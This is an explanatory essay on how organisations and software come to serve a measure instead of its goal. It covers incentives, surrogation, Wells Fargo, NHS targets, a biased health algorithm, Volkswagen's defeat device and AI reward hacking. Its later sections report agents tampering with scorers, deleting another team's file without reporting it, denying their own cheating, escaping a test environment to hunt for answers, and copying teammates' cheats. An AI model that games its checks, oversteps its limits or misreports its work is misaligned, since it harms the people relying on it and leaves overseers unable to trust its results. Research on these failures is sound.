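The trainer would have left the classroom even if the placement count had been accurate. A way to measure teaching would help, as would a different division of labour. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers should give the most easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, even if the two are equally able. The city could pay placement officers by results and teachers a salary.

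The model fits some otherwise puzzling facts about pay and contracts. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's let franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, yet managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. A manager on commission could neglect a restaurant she doesn't own, whereas a franchisee who did so would damage her own property. Home improvement contracts rarely penalize delay, although commercial building contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality, but they also mention that homeowners' frequent design changes could explain the difference.

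*Incentives for Lawyers* (2017) cites more direct evidence from Drago and Garvey's 1998 survey of Australian workers, mostly in manufacturing. The workers helped each other less when promotion depended on individual performance, as the model predicts when an employer can see individual output but not who helped whom.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The trainer in this example knows what she is neglecting, and if the city dropped the bonus, she would go back to teaching. Accounting researchers have studied people who might keep pursuing the measure even without a bonus. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) gave the name *surrogation* to managers' tendency to act as though a measure were the thing it represents. For example, a company sets out to please its customers and tracks its progress with a satisfaction survey. After a while, its managers think of a high survey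 score as the strategy itself.

The explanation draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who argued that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A manager trying to judge whether customers are happy may instead check whether the satisfaction score went up. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that managers had a stronger tendency to treat a measure as if it were the strategic aim itself when their pay depended on a single measure of that aim than when it depended on several.

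The same three researchers next asked whether involving managers in strategy would reduce surrogation. In *Strategy selection, surrogation, and strategic performance measurement systems* (2013), managers who had chosen the strategy surrogated less, but deliberating about it without choosing it did not reduce surrogation. The paper describes involvement in the choice as both necessary and sufficient to mitigate surrogation. "Necessary" can apply only to the kinds of involvement the paper compared, since the 2012 experiments had already reduced surrogation by using more measures.

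Experiments on pay cannot easily show that anybody is confused. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 people online and asked each to act as the general manager of a city water plant and choose one of nine cheaper ways to treat the water. All nine met the official standard, but they could reduce the quality of the water, which might harm very young, very old or sick residents. Half the participants received a fixed payment worth $5, and half received a bonus equal to 20% of the plant's savings in an experimental currency. On the nine-point scale, where a higher number indicated more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a large difference of about one standard deviation.

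Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid and cared only about savings within the legal limit, and told the rest that it was flexible and would heed warnings about quality. The first group averaged 6.03 and the second 5.58, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

The effect of the bonus is real, but "surrogation" may be the wrong word for it. A participant who knew that the plant existed to supply safe water but wanted a few more dollars would have made the same choice. Kerr's argument and the multitask model would both predict the result without assuming that anyone had forgotten the plant's purpose.

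*Surrogation*, a research abstract on measurement and mental effort, reports that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, or treat the measure as if it were the strategy. They did so even when their pay did not depend on the measure, so greed cannot explain the finding. The abstract also reports support for the idea that surrogation saves mental effort. A brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, found that brain regions that respond more strongly to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more strongly to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. This makes a measure easier to hold in mind, but it doesn't show that the participants mistook measures for strategy.

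Other proposed remedies have less evidence behind them. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) describes an experiment on product innovation in which a more flexible measurement system reduced surrogation under some conditions. In Auburn University's *Why measures often hijack strategic objectives* (2025), a researcher named Black recommends teaching managers what surrogation is. This is sensible and inexpensive, but Black offers it as advice, not a tested result. Using several measures has the best support, though it may work partly because, as Holmstrom and Milgrom argue, more measures leave less of the job unmeasured. In that case, it would help even people who had never confused the measure with the goal.

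The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, in which the measure alters what people want. In *Value Capture* (2024), he considers people whose values are rich and hard to put into words. They enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and begin to reason from that version instead. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count. She may still know that steps are not the same thing as health, but no longer care about the difference.

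Nguyen's main objection to value capture is that a number shared by thousands of people cannot fit any one person's life. A step count does not account for swimming, bad knees or whether the walk was enjoyable. But people can benefit from deliberately simplifying their aims, as they do when they play games, and a step count has presumably led some people to exercise more. Nguyen gives a philosophical account and does not estimate how often capture happens or how long it lasts. If it is common, staff may keep chasing a bad target after their employer abolishes it.

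### Policies that nobody follows, and policies that do not work

An organisation can also keep its official policies and its daily work apart. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, two American sociologists, argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that many organisations adopt policies and departments because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Staff quietly ignore those that would get in the way of the work. Sociologists call this *decoupling*. It survives because managers avoid close inspection and everyone assumes that the others are acting in good faith.

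The city programme's handbook might promise every trainee a personal career plan. The promise pleases the council, but the trainers are busy and nobody writes the plans. An inspector could discover this in an afternoon by asking to see ten plans.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), describe a failure that the inspector would miss. The trainers could write a full plan for every trainee, on time, and the plans could still make no difference to anyone's chances of getting a job. Bromley and Powell call this *means–ends decoupling*, because the organisation follows its policy but the policy does not serve its purpose. If the trainers never wrote the plans, that would be *policy–practice decoupling*. They argue that audits and demands for accountability have made it harder for organisations to keep policies they don't follow, and have made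 ineffective policies more common. Organisations add staff and procedures to show that they comply, and the procedures take up time whether or not they achieve anything.

The claimed shift from unwritten plans to useless ones is plausible, but hard to check. Unwritten plans can be counted by looking through the files, while counting useless ones requires an estimate of what would have happened without them. Reformers who respond to every scandal with more monitoring may therefore be replacing unwritten plans with useless ones, which are harder to detect.

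A policy at the Canadian software company Shopify could lead to the same problem. In April 2025 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, published a memo telling staff that he expected all of them to use AI routinely and that Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. Lütke wanted better and faster work, and using AI is a means to that. But an employee who used AI constantly and got little from it would still have something to report in the review. The memo is evidence of this incentive, but it doesn't show whether staff responded to it in this way.

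### The accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, said it wanted long-term relationships with its customers. It measured those relationships by *cross-selling*, the number of products each household held, and gave branch staff demanding sales quotas. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued an order that set out the bank's own findings. Employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and submitted 565,443 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. Some staff moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active.

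About 85,000 of the deposit accounts had incurred fees, totalling roughly $2 million, an average of about $1.30 across all the suspect deposit accounts. The accounts raised the cross-selling figure but brought the bank almost no income, and the scandal cost it $185 million in penalties that month alone. A wider review in 2017 raised the number of potentially unauthorised accounts to about 3.5 million.

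The bank had rules against such sales and dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking them between 2011 and 2016, but it kept the quotas in place. This resembles the separation of formal rules from daily practice that Meyer and Rowan described. The independent directors' investigation later blamed the "distortion of the Community Bank's sales culture and performance management system" (quoted in CUSO Magazine's *The monster lurking in your data*, 2021), referring to the division that ran the branches. The directors found that this distortion, combined with aggressive management, had put employees under pressure to sell customers things they did not want and in some cases to open accounts without permission.

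Bill Tayler, one of the researchers behind the surrogation experiments, and Michael Harris give a different explanation in a 2019 article that the NZ Herald reprinted. They argue that Wells Fargo never had a cross-selling strategy, only a cross-selling measure, and that its people came to treat the measure as the strategy. They point out that in its earnings report for the third quarter of 2016, the bank described relationships as the strategic focus and cross-selling as the metric.

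Surrogation is a poor explanation of what happened in the branches. A clerk who secretly opens an account in a customer's name does not think he is building a relationship with her. He is trying to meet a quota and keep his job, which Kerr's argument fully explains. Surrogation better explains the behaviour of the managers above him. According to the internal investigation, they believed it was acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to get one good one. That belief makes sense only to someone who has stopped considering how the low-quality accounts affect customers.

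After the scandal, the bank abolished its sales goals, stopped paying staff to cross-sell, and began to judge its strategy by at least a dozen measures. Harris and Tayler approve of these steps, which match their advice to use more than one measure and to loosen the link between measures and pay. Because the bank made the changes together, under intense scrutiny and with new leaders, no one can tell from its later conduct which of them mattered.

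### Waiting times in English hospitals

The English health service is a harder case to judge, because its targets did much of what they were meant to do. From 2001 to 2005 the government publicly rated all NHS trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services, from zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few targets, mostly for waiting times, and chief executives of zero-star trusts risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

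Waiting times fell sharply. One target was for emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood cite figures from the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, showing that 23% of patients spent longer than that in 2002, but only 5.3% did between April and June 2004, although more people were attending. Long waits for planned operations also became much rarer. Carol Propper and colleagues, in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), compared England with Scotland, which had not adopted the same regime of published ratings and sanctions. They concluded that the English policy had shortened waits, so the improvement was not just a general trend in British hospitals.

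Some of the reported improvement was not real. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that about a third of the services had "corrected" their recorded times to get under the limit. When the government assessed emergency departments on a single week's figures in 2003, hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for that week. Some departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour limit applied only from when patients came through the door. In December 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records.

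The worst harm that Bevan and Hood report occurred at a hospital that met its target without falsifying figures. Bristol Eye Hospital had a target for how long new patients waited for a first appointment, but none for follow-up appointments. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. As in the two-task model, the hospital neglected the task that wasn't measured. Patients with diseases such as glaucoma received much of their treatment at follow-ups, and according to evidence given to a parliamentary committee, at least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result of the delays and cancellations.

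Bevan and Hood could not say how much such gaming offset the gains, because the government had done little to look for it systematically. An audit of the ambulance records could have recovered the true response times. But in Bristol the reported waits for new patients were correct, so an auditor checking them would have had no reason to ask about other patients.

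## How software and AI systems come to serve the measure

The managers of Bristol Eye Hospital knew what an eye hospital is for, so they could have worked out how their target was affecting patients with glaucoma. A computer program has only its data and the quantity it was set to predict or maximise. When that quantity differs from the goal, the program will still predict or maximise the quantity, whatever its makers intended. They may have chosen it in good faith, because it was easy to count, or in order to cheat. In AI training, the gap between the score and the goal can also produce behaviour that no one designed.

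### A health score that predicted bills

American health systems offer patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so they use software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools.

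The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of a patient's insurance claims. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the extra help, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The developers had left race out of the data. They had chosen the patient's total medical cost in the following year as the *label*, the quantity that an algorithm learns to predict. Cost seemed a sensible stand-in for need, since sicker people generally receive more treatment and insurers record what it costs.

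The algorithm predicted costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results confirmed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia at a given score.

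Health care spending is about $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore understate Black patients' needs, and making its predictions more accurate would not correct this.

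To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
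| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients it selected. The paper's better-known figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a simulation. Using the original algorithm's ranking, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but none of the three new algorithms selected nearly as high a proportion of Black patients.

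Doctors made many of the final decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers then agreed to work on a version for general use.

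In October 2019, New York State's insurance and health departments told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In 2024, the federal health department adopted a rule that bans discrimination through any tool that supports decisions about patients. However, the rule's requirement to look for risky tools covers only those that use race or another protected trait as an input. The algorithm in the study did not use race, so a hospital could have met that requirement and still missed it.

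The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra help, and even the better label does not measure that benefit. They assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, but a patient may have six chronic conditions that no nurse can improve. The count of conditions also depends on diagnosis, so it can miss people who seldom see a doctor.

### What people click on and what they say they want

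Social networks also have to choose a stand-in for their goal. People write around 400 million posts a day on X, formerly Twitter, and a user reads a few hundred. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms aim to keep users entertained, but that this aim is too general to determine which post to show someone next. Platforms therefore predict *engagement*, the actions they can count. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

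*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each, the first ten that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

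The second set was needed because people choose whom to follow. A user who follows only angry accounts will see angry posts with or without an algorithm.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by a large 0.75 among political tweets alone. They also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and participants felt worse about those opponents after reading them.

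Participants rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones, but they rated its tweets as a whole 0.06 higher. The study therefore does not support a general claim that people dislike what engagement algorithms show them. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed increased the company's measure, the time people spent on the site, but this study found that users valued the feed as a whole barely more.

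Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's tweets, about twenty of them, by that person's answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. People's stated preferences are another proxy, and a poor one if the goal is better relations between political opponents. The pool was small, however, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

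A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result by asking people about their values. It recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring for others. The accounts people followed tended to express values like their own (average correlation 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted from those same accounts correlated negatively with the user's own (−0.15). The mismatch was worse for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

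Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs, perhaps because they were arguing. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with posts would see more posts to argue with. This is a good hypothesis, but there is little evidence for it, since the study had value labels for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would mean about 65 replies. The researchers call for an experiment to test the mechanism.

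These studies compare feeds at one moment, so they cannot show how a feed affects people over time. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between political camps. Those experiments could not detect a slower effect, in which writers learn what the algorithm promotes and write more of it. If that happens, angry posts will also appear in the chronological feed, and comparing the two feeds will understate the algorithm's influence.

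### Volkswagen's two sets of instructions

The developers of the health-risk algorithm chose the wrong quantity by mistake, whereas engineers at Volkswagen understood their measure well and wrote software to game it.

American regulators limit how much a new car may emit of nitrogen oxides, pollutants that irritate the lungs. They test cars in a laboratory, where each car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. The test is a proxy for driving on real roads. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported in a notice of violation that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a *defeat device*, software that detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the laboratory schedule, the software ran the emission controls in full. On the road, it weakened them,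 and the cars emitted between 10 and 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

The agency put the number of such cars in the United States at about 482,000. Volkswagen said soon afterwards that about 11 million cars worldwide had the same type of engine. In January 2017, it agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges in the United States and to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

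The laboratory figures were accurate for a car on rollers, so repeating the test would not have shown regulators what the cars emitted on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and another 5 to 20 times.

For more than a year, Volkswagen still offered technical explanations, and it recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It admitted to using the device only when regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it could explain the figures.

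### Training a model on a reward

Someone at Volkswagen had to write the rules that recognised the test. AI developers can get similar behaviour without writing such rules, because their training methods strengthen whatever scores well. A common way to train a language model has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A scoring program gives each answer a number, the *reward*.
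3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group. It then adjusts the model so that answers like the better ones become more likely and answers like the worse ones less likely.
4. The process repeats with new questions, often for thousands of rounds.

Suppose four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.7. One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, divides each answer's distance from the average by the standard deviation. The best answer gets a weight of +1.4, the worst −1.4 and the other two zero, and the training software makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its weight. The calculation does not depend on why the best answer scored 2.

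The reward may come from a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It may also come from an AI judge, or from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that all of these compress what people want into a single score and lose something on the way. A reward model may overrate answers that are long or flattering. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem will give full marks to a lucky guess with made-up working. (Developers can reward approved steps instead of results, though that can fail too.)

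*Reward hacking* occurs when an AI system scores well on its reward or test without achieving what its developers intended. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately created an extreme case. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that depended only on an answer's length, number of citations and amount of legal jargon, and not on whether it was correct.

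The average reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7 during training, but accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 7.2%. The model had mostly stopped answering. The share of its responses that contained a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90% to 10.9%.

Judging by the training logs, the collapse seems to have had a mundane cause. The reward rose with length up to about 308 words, but the model could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and was told to put its answer last. By the end of training, its responses used all 256 tokens, and most were cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk don't yet know whether the model had also learned to avoid committing itself. A small penalty for moving too far from the original model, which is a standard precaution, did not prevent the collapse.

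The trained model still answered about 35 questions and got 65.7% of them right. That might mean that its legal reasoning had survived, but the sample is small, and on another set of questions it answered five and got one right.

The researchers also tracked a second score, which they called the true reward but did not use in training. It gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and it stayed near zero throughout. Their figures for the 320 questions give an average of about +0.10 before training and +0.03 after. A model that guesses yes or no at random averages zero, as does one that never answers. Anyone relying on this score to detect a problem would have seen almost no change, even though the model had gone from answering nine questions in ten to answering one in ten.

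No sensible developer would use such a crude reward, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often it operates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had studied the more ordinary case of a good but imperfect reward model. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its score the "gold" score. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against the imitations. As optimisation continued, the imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

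When the optimisation consisted of generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the change in the gold score followed a simple formula:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the model's output from its starting point. The constant α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The gain is greatest when d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For training in repeated rounds, the logarithm of d replaces d inside the brackets.

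With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks when the developer keeps the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of 1,000 gives up only about 5% of the peak gain, and the gain does not vanish until the best of about 24 million. Selecting somewhat too hard would therefore lose little, but a developer who assumed that more was always better could eventually lose the entire gain, and the reward model's score would not show the loss.

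The gold score peaked higher when the reward model was larger or trained on more data. But the gold score also came from a model, so the curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's, and the divergence from real people's judgement could look different. Not every measure produces such a peak, since that depends on how its errors are distributed in the tail.

### How often current models cheat

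Developers now use language models as agents, which run commands and edit files. An agent can raise its score by writing a longer answer or by changing the program that calculates the score. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.

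In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent had done the job well by the obvious measure, the amount of free space.

Gray Swan tested 20 models, and the table gives seven of the results. Those for Claude and Grok come from a report by InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site.

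| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some reward hacking may be unavoidable, but how much occurs clearly depends on what developers do. The developers in the table all train their models on imperfect rewards, yet the highest rate of reward hacking is almost 80 times the lowest, and the lowest belongs to one of the most capable models. This fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' claim that reward hacking is the "inevitable consequence" of optimising against compressed rewards, and with their expectation that it will get worse as models become more capable.

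AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, came to a similar view after testing models on cybersecurity problems that require them to find a hidden "flag" while staying within set limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's conclusion that training techniques "substantially" shape cheating and that raw capability is not the only factor. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran each model 475 times. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%.

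Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable. AISI found that they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, so those that denied cheating were not necessarily lying.

Cheating also makes a score a less reliable guide to ability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined how leading models performed on a set of hacking exercises. On average, they passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the pass rate overstated their skill by more than half.

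The damage can also spread beyond the test. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The same article mentions Anthropic research, published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

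All of these rates depend on detecting the cheating, which both human reviewers and AI judges can miss. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting exploits in coding tasks, so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. The resulting count is reliable for the planted exploits, but not for any that the test's designer didn't think of.

An agent's behaviour when working alone may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in a team. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (November 2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated on their own, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and the agents carried the habit over to new tasks. In networks of 256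 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. New staff at Kerr's insurance company picked up "When in doubt, pay it out!" in much the same way. A company that chose a model for its low cheating rate could see far more cheating than it expected when it put hundreds of copies to work together.

### Training on cases like the test

A developer whose model does badly on a test of behaviour can train it on examples that resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on older Claude models (*Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic, May 2026). The models' scores on that test improved, but their results on separate audits did not.

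Some less direct training generalised further. The researchers trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is a different task from acting, the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. The paper's title suggests that this may be because a model generalises better from reasons than from examples of correct behaviour, but these results don't establish what the models had learned or what goals they had.

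Anthropic meant the direct training to make its models behave better, and the test score rose. Without the separate audits, the company would have had only a good intention and a favourable measurement, like the reviewer of the city's training programme. Neither was evidence of how the models would behave in situations unlike the test. The same caution applies to the more successful training, because its score of about zero on fictional dilemmas is also a result on one test.

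Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. But its public ranking gives developers a reason to improve their place, and they can write practice scenarios that resemble the published descriptions. If cheating rates on the tracker fall over the next year, someone will still have to check whether agents have also stopped deleting other people's files in ordinary work.

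## Why judging by intentions leaves failures uncorrected

Anthropic's separate audits gave it the start of a feedback loop, in which someone compares a system's actual effect with the goal and changes the system to close any gap. An evaluator who looks at the intended effect instead finds no gap, so nobody changes the system.

### A gap that grows by two points a year

Suppose the invented city wants its training programme to raise the trainees' employment rate 20 percentage points above what it would have been without it, and at first the programme does so.

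gap = intended effect − actual effect

The gap starts at zero and grows by 2 points a year, because local employers change what they want and the course falls behind. At the end of each year, the managers remove half of the gap they can see.

Suppose the gap between a system's intended and actual outcomes grows by 2 points each year, and the people running the system then remove half of the gap they see. If they see all of it, the gap settles at 2 points, because each year it grows to 4 and they remove 2. If their proxy shows only a quarter of the gap, they remove an eighth of the real gap each year, and it settles at 14. If they judge by intention, they calculate 20 − 20 = 0 every year and remove nothing, so the gap keeps growing.

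| Gap after | Managers see all of it | Managers see a quarter | Managers judge by intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 years | 1.8 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 20 years | 2.0 | 13.0 | 40 |

After ten years of being judged by what it was meant to do, the course no longer improves anyone's chances of getting a job. From then on, trainees would be better off not taking it.

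Managers with the poor proxy cannot tell that it is poor. Once their gap has settled at 14 points, it grows to 16 each year, and they see 4 of those points and remove 2. Managers who see the whole gap also find 4 points and remove 2. The two groups' annual reports would be identical, although the programme with the poor proxy adds 6 points to employment and the other adds 18.

If the gap grows by d each year, and managers see a share s of it and remove a share c of what they see, it settles at

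d × (1 − cs) / (cs)

Here, seeing more of the gap helps managers more than removing a larger share of what they see. Managers who see a quarter of the gap and remove everything they see end up with a gap of 6 points, compared with 2 points for managers who see all of it and remove half. As s approaches zero, the settled gap grows without limit.

The model's assumptions favor the managers, since their corrections always work and the proxy always shows the same share of the gap. Under a Goodhart effect, that share would shrink as staff learned to raise the figure. The table also shows why this kind of failure is hard to catch early, because after one year, judging by intention has left the city only 1 point worse off than seeing everything would have.

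### Do people really do this?

In a television interview broadcast on 7 December 1975, the American economist Milton Friedman called it a great mistake to "judge policies and programs by their intentions rather than their results". Part of the interview is online as *Maintaining a Free Society*, and Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2015) reprints the passage.

Friedman also said that programmes meant for the poor and needy almost always have the opposite effect to the one their sponsors intended, and gave the minimum wage as an example. In a PolicyEd video (2019), he makes the same claim about almost all federal programmes for housing, schooling, health care and job training. The warning is sound, but the generalisation needs evidence about each programme. Someone who assumes that well-meant policies backfire is still inferring the effect from the intention. The English waiting-time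 targets had serious side effects, but they shortened waits, as the government had intended.

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, says he doesn't really see people defend failing systems by pointing to their intentions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, he responds to a reader called Rob, who defended Beer's dictum by arguing that people can protect a failing system from change indefinitely by restating its purpose, since most people are poor at separating intent from outcome. Alexander expects defenders of the current approach to homelessness, for instance, to say that their own group is doing good work and everyone else needs to change, that the system works a little and needs more money, or that it is better than nothing and the reformers secretly want to gut it. He does not expect anyone to concede that a reform would help and then reject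 it because the founders meant well.

Alexander is surely right about that last point, though neither he nor Rob counted any cases. But the excuses he lists can leave a failure uncorrected just as effectively. If the city's managers see the whole gap but blame all of it on local employers, they remove none of it, and after ten years it stands at 20 points, as if they had never looked. The excuse may also be true, for instance if a large factory has closed. "It works a little" and "it is better than nothing" are claims about the programme's effect, so an evaluator with a good estimate of the counterfactual could check them.

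Good intentions may do more harm when they lead people not to check a system's results than when people openly cite them in its defense. This effect would be hard to observe, and it would be consistent with both men's impressions.

People who have not measured a programme's effect can also judge it by effort or felt benefit. A reviewer who judges the city's programme by effort asks how many hours the trainers worked, or how much of the budget reached the classroom. One who judges by felt benefit asks the trainees whether the course helped them. There is experimental evidence about both habits, but the evidence about judging by intention alone is mostly anecdotal.

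Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* includes a defence that does not depend on intention. The host interviewed Greg Boyle, the Jesuit priest who founded Homeboy Industries, a Los Angeles organisation that offers jobs and other help to former gang members. Asked how he knew that it worked, Boyle answered that no gang member would walk through the door if it didn't help. He was using attendance as evidence that people felt it helped them. He also had good reason to distrust outcomes, because an organisation driven by them would take only the people most likely to succeed, as Campbell's employment office did. But comparing Homeboy's clients with equally difficult people who had not come would meet this objection, and attendance is no substitute for that comparison.

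### Boys who were grateful for the help

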